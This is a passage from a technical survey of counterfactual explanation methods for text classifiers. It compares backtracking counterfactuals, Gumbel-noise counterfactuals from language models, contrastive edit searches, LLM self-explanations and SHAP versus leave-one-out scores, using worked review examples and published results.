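Fatemi and colleagues argue that BRACE gives the most practical advice, because it raises the monthly payment less than the nearest input does and changes fewer features than Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals. However, Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals raises the payment less than BRACE does. This is also true for their second applicant, a man with a $14,027 loan, whose payment would rise by 21% under Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals and by 50% under BRACE with λ = 1.2. The case for BRACE therefore depends on how much one values changing few features,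 and on the fact that applicants cannot choose to be three years older.

The answer is also sensitive to λ. Raising it from 1 to 1.2 increases the suggested cut in the woman's loan from $221 to $572. Fatemi and colleagues report stable results after adding noise to the coefficients of one causal equation, but they kept λ at 1.2 in that test. The experiment used four features and a linear model, so it provides little evidence about text classifiers.

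### When backtracking includes an intervention

Fatemi and colleagues prove that, in an invertible model, one of the backtracking solutions always matches the interventional counterfactual. They derive the features that the intervention would produce, then use F⁻¹ to find a background that produces those features under the original equations. That background is a valid backtracking solution.

By the theorem, this solution exists, but a backtracking method may choose a different one. von Kügelgen and colleagues give an example with three equations, X = U₁, Y = X + U₂ and Z = X + Y + U₃, where the U's are background variables. The actual values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. An intervention that sets Y to 3 leaves X at 1 and raises Z to 3. Backtracking from Y = 3 gives the same answer if only U₂ changes, but gives X = 2 and Z = 4 if only U₁ changes. If the kernel treats changes in U₁ and U₂ as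 equally plausible, the most plausible solution raises each by 0.5, which gives X = 1.5 and Z = 3.5.

Invertibility is a strong assumption for text. In the example review, the presence of "dull" is compatible with any noise value from 0 to 0.8, so the text does not determine the background. Any model that turns continuous noise into a choice between words has the same problem. The theorem also assumes that the user knows all the causal equations and that no hidden variable affects several features.

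Without these assumptions, an intervention can produce an outcome that backtracking can't. In the factory with a common stop signal, an intervention can keep line A running while line B stops, but no setting of the signal does this. Liu and colleagues checked how often the original equations could have produced the interventional outcome in three synthetic models where several backgrounds can fit the same observation. The rates were 100%, 88% and 0%.

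The theorem also covers only suppositions about the features. Intervening on a classifier's label would pair the same text with a different label, and no background can produce that pair while the classifier stays the same.

### Limiting which background variables may change

Full backtracking lets every background variable change, including some that have nothing to do with the label. de Aguas and Jullum therefore let the user choose a scope, which is the set of background variables that may change. All the others keep their actual values. If e is the part of the background inside the scope, the kernel becomes:

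B(u* | u) = K(e* | u) if everything outside the scope stays the same, and 0 otherwise

K gives the probability of each change within the scope. The table shows results for the example review under several scopes, all using the same keep-or-redraw rule for the variables that may change. The second column gives the probability that the label is positive before we suppose that it is.

| What may change | Positive label | Score for "dull" and "boring" | Score for "refund" |
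|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion and all three noises | 7.9% | 0.876 | 0.741 |
| Opinion and the noises of "dull" and "boring" | 7.9% | 0.876 | 0.772 |
| Opinion only | 7.7% | 0.913 | 0.788 |
| Noises of "dull" and "boring" | 0.16% | 0.960 | 0 |
| Noise of "dull" only | 0% | no answer | no answer |

If only the noises of "dull" and "boring" may change, "refund" stays in the review and its score falls to 0. The opinion has to stay fixed as well as the noise of "refund", because a change of opinion can remove the word even when its noise is fixed, as the second row shows.

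The last row has no answer because "boring" keeps the label negative whatever happens to "dull". De Aguas and Jullum call such a supposition infeasible. Feasible explanations can still be unlikely. The fourth row describes a writer who disliked the film but avoided both words, which would occur in only 0.16% of the changed reviews. Word scores don't show how unlikely an explanation is, so a user also needs the probability of the new label.

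de Aguas and Jullum tried the method on census records with a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They took 200 people with a negative prediction and let only the noise in education change, redrawing it independently of its actual value. Among the alternatives with a positive prediction, working hours rose in 77% and occupation changed in 63%, averaged across people. Both features depended on education in the causal model, so they could change even though their own noises could not.

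The probability of a positive prediction was 7.6% with this scope and 8.9% when every background variable could change. Using a kernel that kept the new background close to the actual one lowered these probabilities to 3.2% and 5.1%. The causal graph came from earlier research and the equations from fitted models, so the results illustrate the method but do not establish what would raise anyone's income.

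de Aguas and Jullum also connect backtracking to editing. A classifier's label depends only on its input features, so a random editing rule can reproduce a scoped explanation. The rule looks at the actual input and draws a replacement with the probabilities that backtracking gives. For the example review, it would sometimes return the original text, sometimes remove "refund" alone and sometimes remove all three words. Among the edited reviews with a positive label, "refund" would be absent 86.5% of the time, as before. But the rule only amounts to advice if someone can make the edits, and deleting "refund" would still do nothing to the label.

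### When many backgrounds fit the same text

Liu and colleagues developed a version of backtracking for models that are not invertible. It uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics concerned with moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. The starting distribution μ covers all the backgrounds that fit the actual observation. The method looks for a distribution q that covers only backgrounds with the supposed outcome:

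minimise W₂²(μ, q)

W₂² is the average squared distance that the probability moves under the plan that minimizes that average. Liu and colleagues prove that an optimal plan moves each background to the nearest one that produces the supposed outcome.

A distance between backgrounds needs a scale for every variable, and in the example review the explanation depends heavily on the scale chosen for the opinion. If a bad opinion counts as 0 and a good one as 1, the shortest way to a positive label for most backgrounds is to raise the noises of "dull" and "boring" to 0.8 and leave the opinion alone. The opinion changes in only about 3% of cases, and "refund" disappears in about 2%. Counting a good opinion as 0.1 instead, without changing anything about the reviews, raises these figures to about 99% and 86%.

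A second version of the method also requires the changed background variables to be independent of one another, as the original ones are. This rules out solutions in which some writers change their opinion and others change their choice of words. On the scale from 0 to 1, the independent solution with the smallest change keeps every opinion bad and never removes "refund". In one of Liu and colleagues' illustrations, the unrestricted version gives two outcomes equal probability, while the independent version allows only one. They acknowledge that dependence isn't necessarily a fault, since conditioning on an outcome normally creates it.

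The independent version is harder to compute. More generally, the number of backgrounds that fit an observation can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and the largest model in Liu and colleagues' main experiments had only ten variables. They also assume that the causal equations are known, so their method can't be used directly on ordinary reviews.

Optimal transport replaces the kernel with a distance. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any observation and supposed outcome, some kernel gives the same answer as their method, though that kernel may be different for another observation or supposed outcome.

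### Choosing a kernel without data

The main objection to backtracking is that data do not determine the kernel. A large collection of reviews can help estimate how common different opinions and habits of expression are, but it can't show which background would have replaced a particular writer's actual one, because nobody observes the same review under two histories. De Aguas and Jullum accept this and recommend justifying the kernel on scientific grounds or testing several kernels.

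von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest some general requirements. The most probable changed background should be the actual one. The kernel should be symmetric, so that moving from one background to another is as probable as moving back. When the background variables are independent, each should also change independently. These requirements still allow very different answers.

The next table compares kernels for the example review that differ in the probability of keeping each background variable. Every kernel meets all three requirements except the one in the first row, which does not depend on the actual background.

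| Probability of keeping each variable | Opinion good, given a positive label | "Refund" absent, given a positive label | Score for "dull" and "boring" | Score for "refund" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.867 | 0.450 | 0.317 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.859 | 0.703 | 0.562 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.865 | 0.876 | 0.741 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.872 | 0.968 | 0.840 |
| 0.99 for opinion, 0.5 for noises | 0.28 | 0.323 | 0.896 | 0.219 |

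If all four variables are equally likely to be redrawn, the explanation hardly changes. The writer probably liked the film and didn't mention a refund. The word scores change more, because frequent redrawing removes words even when the label stays the same. If opinions are much more stable than word choice, the explanation does change, and the writer most likely still disliked the film but used other words.

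The absence of "dull" and "boring" is certain in every row, because it follows from the classifier's rule. The kernel affects only claims about the opinion and "refund". In this example, "refund" ranks below the other two words in every row, so a user could report the ranking with more confidence than the scores.

This kind of sensitivity analysis covers only the kernels someone thinks to try. The keep-or-redraw rule, from Lucas and Kemp's 2015 model of human reasoning, is quite narrow. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that it either copies a background variable exactly or ignores its actual value, so it doesn't favor small changes. They suggest a more flexible kernel that combines the prior probability of a background with its distance from the actual one.

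de Aguas and Jullum also offer bounds that require less knowledge of the kernel. These use three probabilities:

- φ, that the actual observation occurs
- τ, that the supposed outcome occurs in the changed world
- γ, that the supposed outcome occurs there together with a particular explanation, such as the absence of "refund"

The actual observation and the supposed outcome must overlap with probability at least r = φ + τ − 1. When r is above 0, the probability of the explanation lies between max(0, φ + γ − 1) / r and the smaller of 1 and min(φ, γ) / r. When r is 0 or less, it could be anything from 0 to 1, given only φ, τ and γ.

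For the example review, φ is 25.65%, the share of all reviews that contain the three words. Keep-or-redraw kernels leave the overall mix of reviews unchanged, so τ is 42.5% and γ is 36.85%. The sum of φ and τ is well below 1, and the bounds on the probability that "refund" is absent are 0 and 1, so they don't narrow it down.

The census experiment had the same difficulty, with bounds running from 0 to 1 in 16 of 18 settings. When de Aguas and Jullum added the exact overlap between negative actual predictions and positive changed ones, the median width of the bounds fell to 0.122. But they took that overlap from the fully specified model, including its kernel, and observational data would not usually supply it. In the example review, the exact overlap under the original kernel is about 2%, and adding it still leaves the bounds at 0 and 1.

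## How word scores can be read from a changed label

For a real review, the causal equations are unknown and there is no settled kernel. No published study seems to apply strict backtracking to a text classifier. De Aguas and Jullum tested their method on tables with only a handful of features, as did Fatemi and colleagues. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) builds the causal model from deep generative networks so that it can handle high-dimensional data, but someone still has to supply the causal structure.

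Researchers have come close in two ways. Some treat a language model as the writer of the text, which supplies the equations missing from the causal model. Others use no causal model and search for an edited text that gets a different label.

### A language model as the writer

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, then picks the next token at random with the softmax probabilities. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, separate the random part from the rest. At each position, their version adds an independent random number to every logit and picks the token w with the highest total:

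next token = argmax over w of [ logit(w) + noise(w) ]

If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)), each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. The language model is then a structural causal model whose background variables are the noise values, and once these are fixed, so is the text.

The table shows a made-up case in which a model has written "the film was" and can continue with one of three words. The two sets of noise values, in column order, are A (0.3, 0.9, 1.1) and B (2.5, −0.2, 0.1).

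| | "dull" | "long" | "fun" | Word chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits for an unhappy writer | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Totals with noise A | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 | "dull" |
| Totals with noise B | 4.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | "dull" |
| Logits for a happy writer | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| Totals with noise A | 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.1 | "fun" |
| Totals with noise B | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | "dull" |

Both sets of noise produce "dull" for the unhappy writer, so the word alone doesn't reveal which set was behind it. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore draw noise values at random from those that fit the observed text:

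1. Run the model over the text to get the logits at every position.
2. At each position, draw a total for the observed token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ exp(logit), with the sum running over all tokens. This is the distribution of the highest total.
3. For every other token, draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, allowing only values below the observed token's total.
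4. Subtract the logits from the totals. The remainders are one set of noise values that would have produced the text.
5. Run the changed model with the same noise. If the new text is longer than the original, draw fresh noise for the extra positions.

The uniform noises in the example review are a two-token case of this model. If the writer only chooses between using "dull" and leaving it out, comparing two Gumbel totals is equivalent to checking whether one uniform noise is below a threshold, which is 0.8 for a bad opinion and 0.1 for a good one. If the opinion changes from bad to good and the noise stays the same, a "dull" already in the review remains with probability 0.1/0.8 = 1/8, as in the earlier calculation of the effect of opinion.

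Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to check how precisely researchers can alter a language model. In one test, they edited GPT2-XL so it would place the Louvre in Rome, then generated counterfactuals for 75 sentences that mentioned the Louvre and Paris. Rome appeared as the location in 54.6% of them, and Paris remained in the rest. Other details also changed, such as in one sentence where the founding date moved from 1308 to 1108 and the founder became a pope. Each token depends on the tokens before it, so one changed word can alter the text that follows.

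### What a backtracking version would need

These counterfactuals are interventional because the researchers change the model and keep the noise. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) also keeps the noise but changes the input. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) recovers the noise behind a student's text and replays it under a different prompt. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) is closer to the problem here, since it infers the noise in a causal model of a text's internal representation, then sets a concept to a new value. None of these methods starts from a different label and works back to the noise.

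A backtracking version would keep the language model and change the noise. It would also need a prompt to represent the writer's circumstances, a kernel for how the prompt and noise may change, and a way to find changes that give the new label. The simplest way is to draw changed prompts and noise from the kernel, generate a text from each draw, and keep the texts that get the new label. In the three-word example, the full kernel would produce one such text in about 13 attempts. If only the noises of "dull" and "boring" could change, it would take about 625 attempts.

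Choosing the kernel would also be harder than in the example. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text of 50 tokens has 2.5 million noise values, and a small change to an early one can change all the text that follows. Two backgrounds can therefore be close together and still produce very different reviews.

LIBERTy, which Toker and colleagues generated from known equations, would be a natural dataset for trying this. Someone could redraw the noise terms, persona and template behind a text, have GPT-4o write the new version, and keep it if the classifier's label changed. For an ordinary review written by a person, the method would have to treat the language model as the author. The explanation would then describe how the model could have written a different review, which may not match how the person could have written one.

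The choice of Gumbel noise is an assumption, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge, because two causal models can agree about every intervention and still give different counterfactuals. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that this noise builds in a bias towards the original output, and proposes running the language model again on the changed prompt instead. In the example, a writer whose opinion became good would then keep "dull" with probability 0.1 instead of 0.125, and the expected change in the negative score would be −0.65 instead of −0.61.

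Beckers accepts that the bias is useful for some purposes, such as comparing language models with fewer samples. But a counterfactual explanation is meant to identify a small change in the input that leads to a very different output, and the bias makes such changes harder to find. A backtracking kernel that favours nearby backgrounds has a similar bias, although supposing a new label at least rules out every text that keeps the old label.

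The bias can also preserve a token whose meaning has changed. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which an agent chooses option 2, hiding from a bear. In another scene, option 2 means facing a lion, but keeping the same noise still makes the agent more likely to choose it. The paper's method carries over the meaning of the choice, such as whether it was cautious, instead of the token. For reviews, this suggests defining the kernel over the writer's opinion and other broad traits rather than over millions of token noises.

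### Searching for an edit

A contrastive edit also starts from a different label, but it needs only the classifier. If h gives the label and d measures how much the text has changed, the search solves:

minimise d(x, x*) subject to h(x*) = y*

BRACE, the method of Fatemi and colleagues, does this when its weight on background changes is zero. Methods differ mainly in how they propose new words.

Masked infilling hides a word and uses a language model to suggest replacements that fit the context. BAE (BERT Adversarial Example) does this with BERT, and ranks words for replacement by their leave-one-out effects. Those effects are all 0 in the example review, so they would not rank "dull" above "refund".

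CLOSS, which Pope and Fern (2021) introduced in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, can use the classifier's gradients, which show how small changes to its internal numbers would affect the score. It works as follows:

1. Adjust the numbers that represent the tokens so that the classifier moves towards the new label, with a penalty for each adjustment.
2. Use a language model to turn the adjusted numbers back into words. By default, this gives 30 candidate substitutions for each position.
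3. Estimate a Shapley value for each substitution at the most influential positions. This is the average movement towards the new label over sampled sets of substitutions that include it, minus the average over sets that don't.
4. Add the substitutions with the highest values one at a time, keeping the 15 best partial edits at each stage, and stop at the first text that gets the new label.

The Shapley values in step 3 score proposed replacements rather than the original words, and all the sampled sets have the same size, so these values aren't SHAP scores. They do account for combinations of replacements, which helps when several words support the same label.

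Pope and Fern tested CLOSS on film reviews averaging 57 words and let it change at most 15% of the tokens. It failed to change the label for about 4% of reviews, with either BERT or RoBERTa as the classifier. When it succeeded, it changed about 3% of the tokens, or roughly two per review. BAE failed for 25% of reviews with BERT and 17% with RoBERTa, even after the researchers removed constraints meant to preserve the original meaning.

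The third approach uses a language model to rewrite the text. Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 trained on sentences paired with their counterfactuals. FIZLE's "naive" version prompts a general language model directly for an edit. Its "guided" version prompts the model first for the important words, then for an edit that changes some of them.

*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five methods on BERT classifiers, using 1,000 texts for each of two tasks. The tasks were SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews, and QNLI, in which the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question. HotFlip chooses replacements by gradient, without checking that they read naturally. The CLOSS variant tested skipped the first step above, and FIZLE used GPT-4-Turbo.

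| Method | Labels changed, SST-2 | Similarity to original | Perplexity | Labels changed, QNLI | Similarity to original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, naive | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

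A similarity of 1 means the text is unchanged, and lower perplexity means the text is more natural as measured by GPT-2. Perplexity probably favors Polyjuice, because Polyjuice is itself a GPT-2 model.

CLOSS was the most reliable method on both tasks, while the language models wrote more natural text. Polyjuice and FIZLE had to predict which edits would change BERT's label without using BERT's gradients. GPT-4-Turbo did this well for sentiment, where an edit that reverses the meaning for a reader usually changes the classifier's label. It did much worse on QNLI. McAleese and Keane suggest that it is sometimes impossible to tell which tokens matter without gradients, but letting the language model test its edits on BERT and try again might also have helped.

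### From edits to word scores

An edit shows which words changed, and a collection of edits gives each word a score:

score of word i = valid edits that remove or replace word i / all valid edits

An edit is valid if it produces the new label. In the example review, the smallest valid edit deletes "dull" and "boring" and keeps "refund", so "dull" and "boring" each score 1 and "refund" scores 0.

Under backtracking, the words' probabilities of being absent are also 1, 1 and 0 if only the noises of "dull" and "boring" may change. (The earlier score of 0.960 for this scope is 1 minus the 4% chance that each word would have disappeared anyway.) With the full scope, the probabilities are 1, 1 and 0.865.

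The match for the restricted scope depends on the classifier's rule. Suppose instead that a review needs both "dull" and "boring" to get a negative label. Deleting either word is then a minimal edit. A search that chooses between them at random gives each word a score of 0.5, while one that always returns the first edit it finds gives one word 1 and the other 0. Backtracking with the same two noises gives each word 0.51, because the words occasionally disappear together.

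Suppose also that writers with a bad opinion use "boring" only 50% of the time instead of 80%. The edit search gives the same result, because it limits the amount of change and deleting either word still counts as one change. But backtracking takes into account how plausible each change of background is, and a writer who disliked the film could now more easily have left out "boring" than "dull". As a result, "boring" is absent from 74% of the alternative reviews and "dull" from only 29%.

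Users can add limits to an edit search, such as forbidding changes to certain words or penalising text that a language model scores as unnatural. De Aguas and Jullum point out that these limits don't determine how changing one feature would change the features it influences. For example, a search can return a very positive review that still asks for a refund, even if every sentence scores as natural.

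### Asking a language model which words mattered

The closest published frequency score comes from *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (Tan, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). A language model labels a review, writes a counterfactual, labels the counterfactual, and then lists the k words in the original review that mattered most. This is repeated with random sampling, and each word's score is the share of runs in which the model lists it.

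This score counts how often the model names a word, not how often an edit changes it, and it depends on k. With k = 2, a model that correctly identified the words the example classifier uses would give scores of 1, 1 and 0. With k = 3, it would have to name an irrelevant word in every run. Tan and colleagues ran their experiments without random sampling, so they did not test this score.

They tested whether writing a counterfactual helps the model choose its top words. They masked the chosen words, had the model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment, and then had it label the result. The decision-changing rate is the share of reviews whose label changes.

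On 100 film-review sentences, GPT-4o's top word had a rate of 0.62 when the model named it directly and 0.69 when it first wrote a counterfactual and compared the two texts. For the top five words in long reviews, Llama 3 70B improved from 0.72 to at best 0.80. The two methods differed little on short product reviews. The gap of 0.07 is only seven of the 100 sentences, so this is weak evidence that writing a counterfactual first helps.

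It is also unclear how well the rate measures the importance of the original words. The model may fill each gap with a short phrase, and a strongly worded phrase could reverse the label in almost any position. Measuring the rate for randomly chosen words would show how often this happens, but Tan and colleagues compare only ways of prompting. Like a leave-one-out effect, the rate can miss a word that has a synonym elsewhere in the text, such as "dull" in the example.

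### Counterfactuals that models write about their own labels

A language model that labels texts can also write the edits, but anyone using them to score words first needs to know how often they produce the intended label. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) had seven models answer a question about a text, revise the text so that their answer would change to a specified alternative, and answer again for the revised text. The models gave the second answer either in a new conversation or with the earlier exchange still visible. The table gives the median and range across the models for four of the six datasets.

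| Task | Target reached, new conversation | Target reached, earlier exchange visible |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94% (42–99%) | 86% (32–100%) |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 82% (65–88%) | 94% (35–100%) |
| Relation between two sentences | 72% (23–91%) | 86% (29–98%) |
| Maths problems | 4% (0–13%) | 54% (17–86%) |

The maths results suggest that some models repeat the target answer when it appears in the conversation. A new conversation is therefore a fairer test of whether the edit itself changes the answer.

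In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results for the new conversation, the larger Llama model produced valid counterfactuals more often than the smaller one on all six datasets, and the other two model families gave mixed results. These results don't support their statement that smaller models tend to produce valid counterfactuals more often. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested size more systematically, with ten Llama and Qwen models, two tasks and three prompts. With the plain prompt, edits of film reviews changed the model's own label 3% of the time for the smallest Llama model and 82% for the largest, compared with 17% and 94% for Qwen. Across all settings, each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points.

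One of the prompts told the model to list the words behind its label and then change only those. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this prompt lowers the rate of changed labels but makes the edits look more like human reasoning. Their figures are less clear, since the prompt did better than the plain one in 11 of 20 settings but worse in all six that used Qwen models with at least 14 billion parameters.

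Kalyvas and colleagues call the rate of changed labels "faithfulness", but a changed label shows only that the whole edit was enough to change it. They illustrate their prompts with the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience". One edit turns it into "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", removing or replacing seven words. The prompt that lists words first produces an edit that changes only "dull", "predictable" and "failed". Averaging over the two edits gives those three words a score of 1 and gives "to", "engage", "the" and "audience" 0.5 each, although these four probably had little to do with the label.

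One correction is to restore the changed words one at a time and keep each one that leaves the new label unchanged. If an edit of the example review deleted all three words, this check would restore "refund" and give scores of 1, 1 and 0. But a language model may have dropped "refund" because a satisfied customer wouldn't ask for one, and full backtracking gives the word a high score for the same reason. Without the check, the frequencies would partly depend on which reviews are plausible under the language model. No study seems to have tested whether these frequencies match the results of any stated kernel.

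## Where the methods agree and disagree when the rule is known

The table shows the scores for the made-up review that contains "dull", "boring" and "refund". Under the original "or" rule, either "dull" or "boring" is enough for a negative score of 0.9. Under the added "and" rule, the negative score is 0.9 if the review contains both words and 0.1 otherwise. "Dull" and "boring" always have equal scores, so they share a column.

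| Method | "Or" rule: "dull" and "boring", each | "Or" rule: "refund" | "And" rule: "dull" and "boring", each | "And" rule: "refund" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, deletion | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| SHAP, marginal | 0.17 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| SHAP, conditional | 0.130 | 0.080 | 0.228 | 0.083 |
| Removing one word | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Removing "dull" and "boring" together | 0.8 for the pair | – | 0.8 for the pair | – |
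| Backtracking, opinion and all noises may change | 0.876 | 0.741 | 0.609 | 0.406 |
| Backtracking, only the noises of "dull" and "boring" may change | 0.960 | 0 | 0.470 | 0 |
| Contrastive edits, share that remove the word | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

All these figures are calculated from the two rules, not measured on a trained classifier. The SHAP and removal rows give changes in the negative score, the backtracking rows give changes in the probability that a word is absent, and the last row gives a share of edits, so sizes are comparable only between rows of the same kind. The backtracking rows use the kernel that keeps each background variable with probability 0.8, and assume that the writer's actual opinion was bad.

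Deletion-based SHAP gives the two words the same values under the "or" rule, where either word is enough, as under the "and" rule, where both are needed. The full review scores 0.8 more than an empty text, and SHAP divides that difference equally between the words. Marginal SHAP instead divides the difference between the review's score and the average score across reviews. Under the "or" rule 57.5% of reviews score 0.9, compared with 32.5% under the "and" rule, so the average is higher and the difference is smaller (0.34 against 0.54).

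The leave-one-out effect measures whether removing a word is enough to change the label, and the contrastive edit score measures how often edits that change the label remove that word. The two scores move in opposite directions between the "or" and "and" rules, because removing "dull" is necessary but not enough to change the label under the "or" rule, and enough but not necessary under the "and" rule.

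Backtracking follows the edits but also accounts for how the writer might have come to write something else. Under the "and" rule, a review by a writer who still disliked the film gets a positive label if the writer happens to leave out just one word. The probability that the opinion changed therefore falls from 0.98 to 0.58, and the score for "refund" also falls.

### When SHAP and single removals agree

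Suppose the score of a shortened text is a fixed base plus a fixed amount for each word that remains:

v(S) = b + Σ aᵢ, summed over the words in S

In an additive classifier, putting word i back into the text raises the score by aᵢ regardless of which other words are present, so its Shapley value is aᵢ. Removing the word from the full text lowers the score by the same amount. Each word's deletion-based SHAP value therefore equals its leave-one-out effect.

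Edit frequencies can still differ. If a review scores 0.75, from a base of 0.1 plus 0.5 for "tedious" and 0.15 for "slow", SHAP and single removals both give the words 0.5 and 0.15. Removing "tedious" is the only one-word edit that brings the score below 0.5, so the edit frequencies are 1 for "tedious" and 0 for "slow".

A word's Shapley value also includes its leave-one-out effect, which is the effect of removing the word from the full text. In a text of n words, this effect has a weight of 1/n, or only 2% for 50 words, because the word comes last in one of every n orders. *Feature Importance* (2023) describes the Shapley value, for one choice of value function, as a weighted average of leave-one-out values over smaller models.

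Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, use this breakdown to argue that leave-one-out values cannot be Shapley values outside a degenerate case, but this claim is too strong. Their proof shows that the other orders make a nonzero contribution, but the two values are equal whenever that contribution is (n − 1)/n of the leave-one-out effect, as it is for an additive classifier. The same paper contains a counterexample in its proof about attention flow, a quantity calculated from a model's attention weights. That proof relies on the fact that blocking one token lowers the total flow by the same amount whichever other tokens are blocked.

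Agreement also depends on the scale. The earlier classifier starts at log-odds 0 and adds 4 for one word and 2 for another. In log-odds, SHAP and leave-one-out both give 4 and 2. In probability, SHAP gives 0.30 and 0.20, while the leave-one-out effects are 0.117 and 0.016. Saturation shrinks the leave-one-out effects more because they measure each word's effect only when all the other words are present.

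Trained language models are unlikely to be additive on either scale. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) fitted simple models to the outputs of transformers, the type of network used in BERT and GPT-2. An additive model described the outputs less accurately than a model that gives each token both a value and an importance, even though the additive model had 15 times as many parameters.

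### Redundant words and words that need each other

How far the two methods diverge depends on how the words interact. Any value function can be written as a base plus a term m(T) for every group of words T. The term is the part of the score that appears only when the whole group is present, after subtracting what its smaller groups already explain. For word i,

Shapley value: φᵢ = Σ m(T) / |T|

Leave-one-out effect: Δᵢ = Σ m(T)

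where both sums run over the groups that contain i. SHAP divides each term equally among the group's members, whereas the leave-one-out effect counts it in full for every member.

Under the "or" rule, "dull" and "boring" have terms of 0.8 each, and the pair has a term of −0.8 because the second word adds nothing. SHAP gives each word 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the leave-one-out effect of each is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Under the "and" rule, the single words have terms of 0 and the pair has a term of 0.8, so SHAP also gives each word 0.4, but the leave-one-out effect of each is 0.8. With five words, SHAP would give each word 0.16 under both rules, while the leave-one-out effects would still be 0 under "or" and 0.8 under "and".

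Users can therefore learn more by calculating both scores. A leave-one-out effect below a word's SHAP score suggests that other words can stand in for it, and an effect above the SHAP score suggests that the word depends on others. With two words, the gap is exactly half the pair's interaction term. In longer texts, positive and negative interaction terms can cancel, so a small gap doesn't prove that the words act independently.

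*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the ranking reverses. Its made-up sentiment rule returns 0.9 if a text contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The rule gives 0.9 to "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." The table adds leave-one-out effects calculated from the rule.

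| | "good" | "nice" | "very" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.417 | 0.367 | 0.116 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

SHAP scores "nice" about three times as high as "very", because the rule gives 0.7 for "nice" whenever "very good" is incomplete. But the rule never checks for "nice" in this review, so deleting the word doesn't change the score. Camburu and colleagues regard both rankings as correct explanations. The smallest set of words that keeps the score at 0.9 is "very" and "good". They note that such sets distinguish redundant words from words that are needed together, which Shapley values alone can't do.

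Such sets have their own weakness, because they can leave out words that the rule uses. Another made-up rule adds up the sentiment about a beer's appearance, smell and taste, and limits the total to 1. For a beer with "an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", the smallest sufficient set is "amazing" and "appearance", which leaves out the good smell and bad taste because they cancel each other.

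Both deletion-based methods can also be misleading about the same word. In "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", a third rule returns only the sentiment about the smell, −0.3. The rule assigns each sentiment word to the nearest aspect, so deleting "Tastes" attaches "horrible" to the smell and lowers the score to −1. "Tastes" gets a Shapley value of 0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar", and its leave-one-out effect is 0.7, the largest in the sentence. Camburu and colleagues call the Shapley result an artefact of deleting words. Deleting "Tastes" would change the score, but that explains little about how the rule scored the original sentence.

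### Words the classifier ignores

Deletion-based SHAP, marginal SHAP and single removals all give 0 to a word the classifier ignores. A search for minimal edits also gives it 0, because an edit that removes the word would still work if the word were left in.

Conditional SHAP can give such a word credit, as it does for "refund". With kept words K = k, restoring an ignored word r changes the value function by

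E[f | K = k, r present] − E[f | K = k]

This differs from 0 whenever r helps predict missing words that the classifier reads. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example in which one variable influences a second, the second influences a third, and only the third directly affects the outcome. Once the third is known, the other two add no information about the outcome, but their Shapley values are about 0.33 and 0.83 out of a total of 3.

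Backtracking gives a word the classifier ignores a positive score if a background variable that is allowed to change affects both that word and the words the classifier reads. In the example, this variable is the writer's opinion. Keeping the opinion fixed reduces the backtracking score for "refund" to 0, but its conditional SHAP score stays at 0.080, because "refund" is still correlated with "dull" and "boring" across the population of reviews.

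Suppose, as an extreme case, that every writer with a bad opinion used all three words and nobody else used any of them. Under the "or" rule, conditional SHAP would then give each word 0.133, and full backtracking would also score the three equally. Deletion-based SHAP would still give 0.4, 0.4 and 0, because the classifier would not have changed.

### Triggers planted in language models

In a single-author preprint, Delaunay tested how well explanation methods recover a known rule from real language models. Delaunay used the "decision models" described earlier and planted a rule in the question put to the model, for example that any note mentioning "velvet" must count as an emergency. The notes were routine, and without a code word the models gave an emergency a probability below 0.02.

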